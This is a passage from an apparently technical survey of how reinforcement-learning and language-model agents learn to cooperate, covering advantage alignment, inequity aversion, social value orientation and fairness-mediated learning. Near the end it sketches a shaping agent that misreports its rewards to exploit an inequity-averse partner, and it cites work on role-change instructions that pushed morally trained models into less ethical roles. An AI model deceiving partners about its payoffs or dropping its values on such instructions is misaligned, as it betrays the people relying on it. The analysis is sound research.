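The formula contains A₂, so training requires the partner's advantages. These are easy to get when one developer trains both agents and knows both rewards, but hard to get when the partner belongs to another organisation, which is when resistance to exploitation matters most. The trained agent no longer needs them, so a developer can train it against copies and then deploy it among unfamiliar agents, as long as those agents behave enough like its training partners. Duque and colleagues made item values public in their negotiation game for a related reason. With private values, their agents would have had an unfair advantage over PPO agents because they had access to the partner's value function.

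Training is also unreliable. In Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight seeds ended in greedy play, so the averages combine successful and failed runs. The table's average for Trust-and-Split is 41.6, out of a maximum of 50. If the two failed seeds earned the defectors' 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46.

The failures fit the theorem, since greedy play is a point where training can settle. But Piche and colleagues also found that in the poor runs, the probabilities the model used to generate text drifted away from those the training code calculated for the same text. This corrupted the updates, and the agents often stopped following the required format. Better engineering might fix some of these runs without any change to the theory.

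Olmo3 7B Instruct did worse still, with all three runs diverging after roughly 400 steps and producing malformed text. These runs used Qwen's prompt and settings without tuning them, so the method may yet work on Olmo3, but for now the positive language-model results come from one model family. Every game also had only two players, so the problem of blaming a whole group for one player's defection remains untested in language models.

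### Companies and investors under climate risk

A later study moved to a larger economic simulation. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, used InvestESG, which models five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each year, investors choose which companies to fund, and companies choose what share u of their capital to spend on limiting climate change. A company's capital is then multiplied by

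(1 − u)(1 + g)(1 − XL),

where g is market growth, X is the number of climate disasters that year and L is the company's loss from each. Spending on mitigation costs the company immediately and lowers the risk for everyone in later years.

Whether this is a social dilemma depends on how much risk each dollar of mitigation removes. If each dollar removes very little, mitigation is not worth the cost even for the group. If it removes a great deal, a selfish company will pay for mitigation alone. The dilemma occurs in between, where mitigation benefits the group but not the company that pays for it. Duque and colleagues proved that this middle range exists in a simplified version where investors never move their money.

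The original settings did not appear to fall in that range. The outcome barely changed even when investors had environmental incentives so strong that they hardly cared about profit, so the researchers made mitigation 70 times as effective. The simulation's designers had calibrated the original value to published estimates of the cost of limiting warming to 1.5°C, so the modified version is a better test of the algorithm than of climate policy.

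The main baselines were independent PPO agents with several levels of environmental incentive. Advantage alignment agents had no such incentive, yet they produced the highest total wealth and spent the least on mitigation. They reduced the final yearly disaster risk to 0.48, the lowest level possible in the simulation, by spending while risk was rising and then stopping. They also spread capital more evenly across companies.

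The selfish PPO agents spent more and ended up poorer, which is odd for a social dilemma, where selfish agents should spend too little. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better timing and coordination rather than from overcoming a temptation to free ride. The training set-ups also differed, because under advantage alignment all the companies shared one network and all the investors shared another, whereas the PPO agents had separate networks. The researchers chose the arrangement that worked better for each method.

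They also compared advantage alignment with summed rewards, using both independent PPO and MAPPO, a version of PPO in which a central network estimates returns from all agents' information. With more than two companies and two investors, the summed-reward agents failed to find the best joint policy, while advantage alignment still found it with up to ten agents. The researchers suggest credit assignment explains the difference. All agents in each run used the same method, so the results do not show how companies using advantage alignment would fare against a selfish competitor.

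### Cooperation that comes from a slow critic

In the investment study, Duque and colleagues also propose a reason why the method tends to find cooperative equilibria when its own theorem allows bad ones. Let b be the average value of S, the discounted sum of an agent's past advantages. The modified advantage then splits into

A* = A₁ + βγbA₂ + βγ(S − b)A₂.

The middle term is an ordinary prosocial objective with a fixed weight of βγb, and when that weight equals 1, the objective matches the summed reward. With accurate estimates, b is zero and the term disappears. In practice, a second network called the critic estimates expected returns, and its estimates lag behind the improving policy. Returns therefore exceed the estimates, so b is positive and the agents start out partly prosocial. As the critic catches up, this bias fades and reciprocity has to sustain the cooperation.

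If this is right, some of the cooperation comes from an estimation error that a better critic would remove. The argument also assumes that returns are rising. When agents start out cooperating and then move toward defection, their returns fall, the critic overestimates them, and b turns negative. The same error would then push the agents toward spite.

The language-model results suggest that cooperation does not depend on this bias. Piche and colleagues used no critic. They compared games from the same batch, which makes the average advantage zero, and therefore b too. Most of their agents still learned to cooperate. The bias may matter more in simulations like InvestESG, but the researchers did not train the same agents with the bias subtracted, which would settle the question.

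## Preferences about how rewards are divided: inequity aversion and social value orientation

In advantage alignment, the weight on a partner's payoff varies with the agent's recent experience, while the agent's reward stays the same. A designer can get a similar effect by making the reward depend on how the agent's payoff compares with everyone else's. Researchers have borrowed two such objectives from studies of human behaviour: inequity aversion from economics and social value orientation from psychology.

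### Inequity aversion in the running example

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula in *A theory of fairness, competition, and cooperation* (1999). If N players earn r₁ to r_N, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The α term penalizes being behind others (disadvantageous inequity), and the β term penalizes being ahead of them (advantageous inequity). In the running example, the row player's utilities are as follows.

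| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −4α |
| Defect | 4 − 4β | 1 |

Once β reaches 1/4, cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns −4α, so defecting is better for any α. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, like the Stag Hunt. An inequity-averse agent is therefore harder to exploit than one trained on the summed reward, which keeps cooperating with a defector. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because both players earn 1 and neither incurs a penalty.

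Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability p does better by cooperating only if

p > (1 + 4α) / (4(α + β)).

With α = 0 and β = 0.5, this threshold is one half. Raising α to 0.5 increases the threshold to three quarters, so the penalty for being behind makes cooperation harder to start. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, which would put the threshold above one half. If two naive learners with such preferences start by cooperating half the time and ignore the past, they will end up defecting, as selfish learners do.

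Larger groups need a larger β to sustain full cooperation. If a cooperator's 3 points are split equally among the other players, the minimum β is 0.25 with two players, 0.57 with five and 0.75 with ten, because a lone defector in a larger group gets less far ahead of each of the others. With β = 1 and α = 0, an agent in a group of five should cooperate only if at least three of the other four do, so a couple of inequity-averse agents among selfish ones would stop cooperating.

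### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The formula assumes that each player receives a single payoff. In a longer game, rewards arrive at different moments, and the latest ones reveal little about who is ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore compared running totals in which old rewards fade:

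eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t).

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. At each step, the agent trains on its latest reward minus the two penalties, which are computed from the running totals e instead of the rewards r.

The strongest results in the paper came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. β can be this far below the thresholds above because a point of reward stays in the running total for many steps and adds to the penalty at each one. If γλ is 0.95, for example, the penalties from a single point add up to about 20 times the first one, so a β of 0.05 acts more like a β of 1.

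### Different penalties for different dilemmas

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on early versions of Clean Up, a public goods game where somebody has to give up reward to do necessary work, and Commons Harvest, a commons game where everyone has to limit their harvesting. In both games, a player can penalize another with a beam that subtracts 1 from the player's own reward and 50 from the target's.

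Selfish agents did badly in both games. The effect of each penalty depended on the game.

| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for being ahead | Large improvement when all five agents had it | Small improvement when all five agents had it |
| Penalty for being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent in five had it |

In Clean Up, an agent penalized for being ahead can reduce that penalty fastest by cleaning, which creates apples for the others to eat. In the successful groups, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. The penalty for being behind gave agents a reason to fine others, but being fined does little to teach an agent to clean.

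In Harvest, agents must show restraint, which they can learn from being fined the moment they overharvest. The penalty for earning more than others was a less reliable signal because it depended on where apples happened to be growing.

Fining was very wasteful, however. In a group of five with α = 5, an agent loses 1.25 at every step for each point by which any one player is ahead of it, so it soon recovers the 1 point it gives up to impose a fine. The group ate far more apples than its total reward reflects, because fines cancelled much of the gain. In Clean Up, this loss did not occur, but agents cooperated only when many of them were inequity-averse, so Hughes and colleagues concluded that their "guilty agents are quite exploitable".

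In a further test, delaying the penalty for being ahead removed its benefit in Clean Up, and delaying the penalty for being behind removed its benefit in Harvest. In both games, selfish behaviour brings immediate rewards but causes harm much later, so a learner has trouble connecting the two. Inequality between players appears immediately, so a prompt penalty can signal the harm early. A delayed penalty still penalises inequality over the whole episode, which suggests that much of the benefit came from easier learning and not just from different preferences.

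### Equality at a lower level

Both penalties are zero whenever everyone earns the same, even if everyone earns very little. An inequity-averse agent can therefore reduce its penalty by making others worse off. Hughes and colleagues showed this in a game where two players sat in separate rooms and one room held twice as many apples. The player in the poorer room could press a button that removed all the remaining apples from the richer room. Pressing it earned the player no apples, but agents with the penalty for being behind still pressed it.

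The penalty for being ahead can have a similar effect. In another of these games, agents with that penalty gave away apples they could have eaten, which benefited the other player. But in a two-player game with β above 1, an agent that is ahead can also raise its utility by throwing reward away, because the penalty shrinks whether the poorer player gains or the richer player loses.

### A target angle

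Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide outcomes between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a training objective. If an agent earns r and the other players earn r̄ on average, its reward angle is

θ = arctan(r̄ / r).

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it earns the same as the others' average and 90° if it gets nothing. The designer chooses a target angle, and the agent trains on

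r − w × |target − θ|,

where w sets the size of the penalty for missing the target.

With a target of 45° in the running example, and w measured per degree, both equal outcomes hit the target and both unequal outcomes miss it by 45°. The agent gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 − 45w for exploiting a cooperator, −45w for being exploited and 1 for mutual defection. Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as exploiting one once w reaches 1/45, but defecting against a defector is always better than cooperating with one. In this game, a 45° target is equivalent to inequity aversion with α and β both equal to 11.25w.

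By contrast, a target of 90° makes the agent exploitable once w is above 1/45, because it then does better by cooperating even with a defector. With w = 0.1, it gets −1.5 when both players cooperate and 0 when its partner exploits it. An agent with a target of 75° cooperates with a defector only if w is above 1/15, and one with a target of 67.5° or below never does.

The angle doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs. An agent that earns 4 while others earn 0 misses a 45° target by 45°, and so does an agent that earns 0.4 while others earn 0. If a designer multiplied every payoff by ten, w would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect, while α and β could stay the same. McKee and colleagues tuned w separately for each of their two games, choosing 0.2 for one and 0.1 for the other.

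Two years later, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a weighted sum:

r cos(target) + r̄ sin(target).

With two players and a 45° target, this equals the summed reward divided by √2. The table shows the effect of the change in the running example.

| Outcome | Inequity aversion | 45° target, penalty | 45° target, weighted sum |
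|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4.24 |
| Only the agent cooperates | −4α | −45w | 2.83 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 4 − 4β | 4 − 45w | 2.83 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Under the weighted sum, cooperation is the dominant strategy for any target between about 18.4° and 90°, so a 45° agent cooperates with everyone. Under the penalty, the same agent cooperates only if it expects its partner to cooperate. Two papers can therefore both report results for "45° agents" that respond to a defector in opposite ways.

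### Mixed and uniform populations

McKee, Gemp and colleagues used the penalty version to test whether populations do better when their members have different targets. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Clean Up or HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest with apples in separate patches. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, with mean targets from 15° to 75° and a standard deviation of about 6° to 11° within each population.

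The table gives selected results. An equality score of 1 means that all agents earned the same, and 0 means that one agent got everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: total reward | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
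| Uniform 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform 45° populations produced barely any reward in Clean Up. One possible reason is that mutual defection satisfies the target, because agents that all earn nothing are already equal. The weight may also have been wrong for them, since the researchers tuned it on populations of 90° agents.

Uniform 90° populations earned much more reward but divided it very unevenly. Every agent's target required the others to receive the reward, so they could not all meet it. Most agents supported the group while a few collected the apples. The researchers see this as a form of the lazy agent problem, in which agents do well on the social part of their objective and stop learning the task.

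Mixed populations had a higher median return than uniform ones, at 27.8 versus 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Clean Up. The median is less sensitive than the total to a few very successful agents. The researchers conclude that diversity helps agents learn more general policies.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity. The best mixed populations had a mean of 75°, and there were no uniform populations at that angle, so they may have done well because 75° is a good target for these games. At 45°, the only mean that both kinds of population shared, the difference in total reward was smaller than the variation between mixed populations. More variation within a population slightly raised the median return in HarvestPatch when the mean target was high, but did not clearly raise it in Clean Up.

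The targets affected behaviour. In one successful mixed population from each game, examined over 100 episodes, agents with higher targets left more endangered apples uneaten, kept farther away from others while harvesting and cleaned more of the river. They also went to clean while there were still apples to pick, which helped prevent shortages. On average, though, the agents were somewhat more selfish than their targets specified.

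### A selfish learner facing fixed orientations

In a follow-up study, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) used grid-world versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. For each game, they trained four agents with the weighted sum, at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, where a negative angle rewards an agent for lowering the other player's payoff. They then froze these four agents and trained a new, selfish agent against them, so that it could learn how to respond to different orientations.

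In the Stag Hunt, the selfish agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned the reverse, which is the profitable response in that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to defect against everyone.

The weighted sum predicts this last result. A 60° target gives the other player's reward 1.7 times as much weight as the agent's own, so cooperation is best whatever the partner does. Madhushani and colleagues report that the frozen agents had learned only unconditional policies in the prisoner's dilemma, some cooperating and some defecting. A selfish learner therefore lost nothing by defecting. The experiment did not include 45° agents trained with the penalty, which might have resisted.

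The researchers had hoped that varied training partners would also prepare the selfish agent for unfamiliar ones. They tested it with new partners and scored it from 0 to 1. Compared with training against four selfish agents, training with varied partners raised the score from 0.856 to 0.876 in the Stag Hunt, but lowered it from 0.745 to 0.696 in Chicken and from 0.777 to 0.738 in the prisoner's dilemma. With three training runs per game, these differences are too small to show much about whether varied partners help or hurt.

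### Human partners

People responded differently to prosocial agents than to selfish ones. McKee, Bai and Fiske ran three studies with 501 participants in total, using a version of the Coin Game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. The agents had targets of 0° or 45° under the weighted sum. Half of each kind also moved at random half the time, to make them look less competent.

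In the first study, each of 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds and earned 10 cents a point. They rated the 45° agents as much warmer than the selfish agents (an average of 2.52 versus 0.75 on a five-point scale) and preferred them as partners. A second study with 99 people found the same results with payoffs that were never negative.

In the third study, 301 people each played one round with a single agent, then decided whether to play the next round with it or alone. A one-point increase in perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds of choosing the agent again. Perceived warmth and competence together predicted this choice better than the participant's score did, although competence alone had no clear effect.

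These results suggest that a prosocial agent could benefit from its objective even if partners sometimes take advantage of it, because people may choose to keep working with it. Several participants did take advantage of the 45° agents, and some said afterwards that they felt guilty, but a selfish program would have no guilt to restrain it. The studies were short, and only the human could choose to leave, so they don't show whether people would keep treating a compliant agent well over time.

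### When the agent cannot see others' rewards

All of these objectives require the agent to know the other agents' rewards, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) replaces these rewards with estimates. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies this model to the other agents' observations and actions, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place. The method uses these estimates in the usual formulas for inequity aversion and social value orientation.

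They tested the method in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Escape Room. In Escape Room, some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave. In every game, the best agents trained on estimated rewards did better than selfish agents. In Escape Room and Clean Up, they matched agents that saw the true rewards. With inequity aversion in Clean Up, they produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, where the estimates were least accurate, agents that saw the true rewards produced more.

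Hughes and colleagues' running totals make an agent that has just cleaned the river look poor, even though it is about to have plenty of apples. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added an estimate of future reward to each total. Separately, they kept a record of earnings across episodes, and the agents in Escape Room then shared the role that reduces an agent's own reward instead of leaving it to the same ones.

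The estimates are accurate only if all agents value the same things. If two agents want different things, the estimate measures how well off the first would be in the second's position. Even with shared values, predicting an average reward can hide inequality. Suppose a partner earns 0 or 4 with equal chance and the agent always earns 2. Their average rewards are equal, so a penalty based on averages is zero, but the expected penalty based on actual rewards is α + β. The agents still need access to each other's observations and actions during training, which companies may be unwilling to share.

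### What a shaping partner could do

No published experiment appears to have trained a shaping agent against learners with inequity aversion or a social value orientation. The agents in Madhushani and colleagues' study were frozen, so their selfish partner had no learning to shape. The running example still shows what a shaper might gain or lose.

Suppose A never cooperates after a defection and returns B's cooperation with probability c. B is a naive learner whose penalty for being behind applies to average payoffs over a long game. If B cooperates at rate q, A finishes 4(1 − c)q points ahead, and B's utility is

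1 + (3c − 1)q − 4α(1 − c)q.

B gains by cooperating more only if c is above (1 + 4α)/(3 + 4α). The table shows this limit and the payoffs when A offers B terms just above it.

| α | A must return cooperation with probability above | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.33 | 3.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 3.40 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.29 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 3.09 | 2.74 |

The penalty for being behind therefore protects B by making unfair offers unattractive. It also makes B abandon cooperation faster after A defects. With α = 0.5, the cycle of exploiting B and then restoring its cooperation earns A 2.8 on average, less than the 3.3 the same cycle earns against a selfish learner and the 3 from steady cooperation.

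The protection can lower a player's own reward in other games. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a language model to shape a selfish partner in a repeated game of Chicken, where it earned 2.98 a round and its partner 1.01. In the Chicken game from the previous section, a cooperator gets 1 against a defector's 4, and both get 0 if they both defect. A selfish player gives in to a committed defector because 1 is better than 0. A player with α above 1/3 would rather defect and leave both with nothing. That may deter a shaper that learns from the result, but it hurts both players if the shaper does not back down.

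The penalty for being ahead gives a shaper something to manipulate. Suppose A can misreport its rewards and claims to have earned 4 less than it really did in every round. B's utilities become:

| | A cooperates | A defects |
|---|---|---|
| B cooperates | 3 − 4β | 0 |
| B defects | 4 − 8β | 1 − 4β |

B never appears to be behind, so α has no effect. A β above 1/4, which made B willing to cooperate with a cooperator, now makes cooperation better for B whatever A does. A can exploit this by defecting in every round, earning 4 while B earns 0.

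A shaper might not need to lie to look poor. If running totals of reward fade over time, it could take a large reward and then collect nothing until it looked poor again. Estimating a partner's rewards from its behaviour, as Mohamed and colleagues do, would make false reports useless, but a partner could still behave in ways that make it look worse off. Units also matter, as they do with a summed reward, because an honest partner looks poorer if a designer records its rewards in larger units.

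### Moral rewards for language models

Researchers have started to train language models with similar added rewards. Such rewards may be needed, since *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that language model agents often failed to behave morally in repeated dilemmas, especially when doing so lowered their own payoff.

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) fine-tuned models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral rules. Some rules were utilitarian and others deontological, meaning that they judge an action by whether it breaks a duty. A utilitarian reward that adds up both players' payoffs is the same as the summed reward and has the same risk of exploitation. A deontological reward can avoid this risk. In the running example, a designer could fine the agent for defecting right after its partner has cooperated. Any fine above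 1 would make returning cooperation worthwhile, and the agent could still defect against a defector without being fined. Such a rule needs only the partner's last move, so misreported rewards would not affect it.

Tennant and colleagues found that this kind of training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the strategies the model learned also carried over to other matrix games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that those games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general moral principle.

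Models can also learn from examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the best choices for a selfish player and for a player with moral preferences, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate one or the other. This method gives precise control over the preferences in the training data, but the model does not learn from the consequences of its choices or learn how a partner might respond.

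Economic formulas can also describe the behavior of models that were not trained on them. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a language model agent retaliated when its partner suddenly became greedy and cooperated again when the partner stopped. The researchers explained this by turning an inequity-aversion term on for one round and off for the next. Since they calculated the term from the same moves they were explaining, the fit does not show that the model has a stable aversion to inequity.

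*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) is the most direct test of whether moral training survives pressure. Singh trained models with moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, then instructed them to adopt less ethical roles. After moral training, a 27-billion-parameter model resisted these instructions much better, but its accuracy on a standard ethics test fell by about 11 percentage points. It also remained vulnerable to instructions to play a fictional character. These attacks used text to change the model's role, and none came from a partner that learned over many games which behaviour earned it the most.

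## Prosocial learners among selfish ones, and disagreement about what is fair

Developers usually choose an objective for their own agent and judge it by what that agent earns. In the running example, an agent trained on the summed reward always cooperates, and a naive agent trained on its own reward always defects. If the other developer picks the summed reward, selfish training earns 4 and the summed reward earns 3; if the other developer picks selfish training, they earn 1 and 0. The choice of objective is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma. Piche and colleagues' language models came close to this pattern in Trust-and-Split, where selfish training earned slightly more than the summed reward against a summed-reward partner and much more against a selfish one. If developers copy whichever objective earns the most, they will eventually stop using the summed reward.

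This argument assumes that a prosocial agent cooperates unconditionally. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) studied a prosocial rule that doesn't, and found that it could replace selfish learning.

### A learner that switches between efficiency and fairness

Their rule, fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), has two objectives. One is to raise the total of both players' payoffs, and the other is to reduce the difference between them. At each step, the learner pursues the total with probability

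ω = exp(−(payoff difference)² / 2σ²)

and equality otherwise, where σ sets its tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, it always pursues the total when payoffs are equal, does so 61% of the time when they differ by 0.1, and about 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3. Inequity aversion, by contrast, adds a penalty for inequality to the agent's own reward, which FMTL never considers separately.

Both FMTL and selfish learners use the five-probability strategies described earlier, which depend only on the previous round. A learner repeatedly draws a slightly altered version of its strategy, computes the payoffs against its partner's current strategy, and switches if its objective improves, which for a selfish learner is its own payoff.

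The researchers first used a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. From 100,000 random starting points, only about 6% of selfish pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When one of the two learners used FMTL, more than 99% of pairs reached the efficient outcome. When both players started by always defecting, pairs with an FMTL learner reliably escaped mutual defection, while selfish pairs never did.

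### Why fairness changes a selfish partner's incentives

In the running example, each act of cooperation lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so it shifts the payoff difference by 4. If A cooperates at rate p and B at rate q, B's payoff exceeds A's by 4(p − q). A can therefore equalise payoffs only by cooperating as often as B does. If A does this for every q, B earns 1 + 2q, which is half the total. A selfish B then does best by maximising the total, which means cooperating in every round.

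The small model from the first section shows how A can get there from mutual defection. Payoffs start out equal, so A tries to raise the total by forgiving a few defections. It can't forgive many, because forgiving 7.5% of them puts B 0.3 ahead, and A then almost always pursues equality. B never cooperates at this stage, so A's response to cooperation doesn't affect payoffs and drifts at random as A adopts new strategies. Once A's probability of cooperating after B cooperates, minus its probability of cooperating after B defects, is more than 1/3, B earns more by cooperating. When B comes to cooperate more often than A, both of A's objectives favour returning cooperation more often.

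McAvoy and colleagues also tested the components separately against a selfish learner. A learner that pursued only the total payoff usually cooperated unconditionally, and its partner exploited it. One that pursued only equality got equal but low payoffs. A third, which switched between pursuing equality and its own payoff, did about as badly as a selfish learner. Inequity-averse agents may do badly too, because their objective also combines equality with their own payoff, although it adds the two instead of switching between them.

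### Where it works and where it makes little difference

The researchers repeated the comparison in seven other games. The payoffs below are for mutual cooperation, cooperating alone, defecting alone and mutual defection, in that order. They call Chicken the snowdrift game.

| Game | Payoffs | Efficient outcome: two selfish learners | Efficient outcome: FMTL with selfish | Fair outcome: two selfish learners |
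|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 6% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 5% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperating alone lowers the total | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 3% | 20% | over 99% |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 63% | 90% | over 99% |
| Stag Hunt, cooperating alone lowers the total | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 38% | 60% | over 99% |
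| Chicken | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 25% | 98% | 27% |
| Chicken, taking turns is best | 3, 0, 9, −1 | over 99% | over 99% | 22% |
| Hero game | 1, 3, 2, 0 | over 99% | over 99% | 32% |

With an FMTL learner in the pair, more than 99% of runs were fair in every game. Efficiency was harder to achieve in games where cooperating alone lowers the total payoff. In the third game, for example, mutual defection yields a total of 6 and a lone cooperator reduces it to 5, so an FMTL learner has no reason to cooperate first. The learner makes mutual defection less likely from random starting points, but cannot escape it once there.

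In the hero game, both players gain if one cooperates and the other defects, but the cooperator gets 3 and the defector 2. Two selfish learners often settle into fixed roles, while pairs with an FMTL learner take turns and average 2.5 each, for the same total.

### Which rule survives

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete. Players meet at random, learn for n steps and earn a payoff, and the rule with the higher average payoff spreads. If x is the share of FMTL learners, it changes at the rate

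dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_F − f_S),

where f_F and f_S are the average payoffs of FMTL and selfish learners.

In the first prisoner's dilemma in the table, selfish learning won when n was below about 20 steps. For somewhat larger n, whichever rule was already common enough won. Above about 60 steps, FMTL took over even when its starting share was one in a thousand.

Selfish learning disappeared even though the selfish member of a mixed pair never earned less than its FMTL partner, because selection depends on average earnings across the population. When FMTL is rare, its users end up earning about 1 each against selfish partners, while selfish learners mostly meet each other and average about 0.06. When FMTL is common, a selfish learner also ends up cooperating and earns nearly as much as everyone else, so selection against the last selfish learners is probably weak.

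With enough learning time, FMTL won in all three versions of the prisoner's dilemma, both Stag Hunts and the first version of Chicken. It did not win in the last two games in the table, where selfish pairs already reach an efficient outcome. FMTL makes the division fairer in those games, but with enough learning time average payoffs hardly differ, so selection barely favours either rule. With less learning time, selection significantly favours selfish learning because FMTL takes longer to settle.

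These results have limitations. The researchers tuned σ in each game, generally to maximise FMTL's payoff against a selfish learner, though they report similar results with σ fixed at 0.25. Players also calculated payoffs using each other's exact strategies, which real agents could only estimate. Most importantly, the only rival was a naive learner. The self-interested shaping agents described earlier also get naive partners to cooperate, and can earn more than 3 a round from them in the running example.

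FMTL has some protection against such a rival. Against the earlier extorter, which returns 60% of its partner's cooperation, an FMTL player falls behind by 1.6 points times its own cooperation rate. With σ = 0.1, the FMTL player would cooperate in fewer than a tenth of rounds, leaving the extorter with at most about 1.2 points. An extorter that adapted would do better to offer equal terms, but McAvoy and colleagues did not run this contest.

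### Do people learn selfishly?

To compare the two rules with human behaviour, McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 60 students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The students did not know that their opponents were computer programs with fixed strategies. Against the strongly extortionate program, a student earned a third as much above the mutual-defection payoff as the program did. Against the strongly generous one, a student fell a third as far below the mutual-cooperation payoff as the program did. In both cases, a student earned an extra third of a cent for each extra cent the program earned, so students earned the most by cooperating in every round.

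A selfish learner should therefore learn to cooperate equally well with both. The students cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds against each program. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time against the generous program but only 33.3% against the extorter. With milder versions of the programs, the overall rates were 64.8% and 39.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

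In simulations, FMTL reproduced the refusal to cooperate fully with an extorter, while selfish learning did not. But a selfish person who thinks ahead might also refuse, hoping to teach the opponent to offer better terms. McAvoy and colleagues note that the difference disappears when people know they face a computer. They attribute this to fairness no longer mattering, but people would also have less reason to try to teach a program. The data are stronger evidence against simple selfish learning than for FMTL.

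### The economics of choosing someone else's preferences

Economists have studied a similar choice, in which someone hires a representative whose preferences differ from their own. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed in *What to maximize if you must* that some difference of this kind benefits the person hiring in almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions and can observe each other's preferences.

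Suppose player i maximises its true payoff πᵢ plus a small distortion of degree τ, such as τ times the other player's payoff. Starting from τ = 0, its true payoff changes at the rate

(∂πᵢ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dτ) + (∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ)(dxⱼ/dτ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two players' actions. The first term is the cost of acting against one's own interest. It is zero because, at an equilibrium, player i has already chosen its best action, so a tiny change costs almost nothing. The second term is the effect of the other player's response, and it is almost never exactly zero. A small distortion in one direction or the other therefore helps.

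A player may earn more by being spiteful, that is, by giving the other player's payoff a negative weight. In one of their examples, a player who chooses x while the other chooses y earns (a − by − x)x. The table below uses a = 3 and shows the true payoff of a player who gives the other's payoff a small weight while the other player remains selfish.

| Weight on the other's payoff | b = −0.5: more effort by one makes the other's effort pay better | b = 0.5: more effort by one makes the other's effort pay worse |
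|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.984 | 1.444 |
| 0 | 4.000 | 1.440 |
| +0.1 | 4.011 | 1.434 |

In the first game, an altruist works harder, which encourages its partner to do the same. In the second, which resembles two firms competing in a market, a spiteful player expands and its rival cuts back. Selection eliminates pure self-interest in both games, but it favours caring about others only in the first.

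The theorem doesn't cover the games that McAvoy and colleagues studied. When players have only a few actions, a small distortion may change nothing, just as a weight below one third leaves defection dominant in the running example. Repeated games have too many equilibria for the method to give a clear prediction. Heifetz and colleagues do cite a related result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, which shows that in symmetric games with finitely many actions, plain payoff maximisation is not stable if everyone is at a symmetric equilibrium worse than the best symmetric outcome, as in mutual defection. FMTL adds an account of learning, since it makes players more likely to find a good equilibrium that selfish players could also sustain.

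### Why others need to know what an agent wants

Other players respond to an agent's preferences only if they can detect them. Heifetz and colleagues note that several studies, including one by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, found that payoff maximisation is stable when preferences are completely hidden. In that case, an altruist gives up payoff without changing anyone's behaviour.

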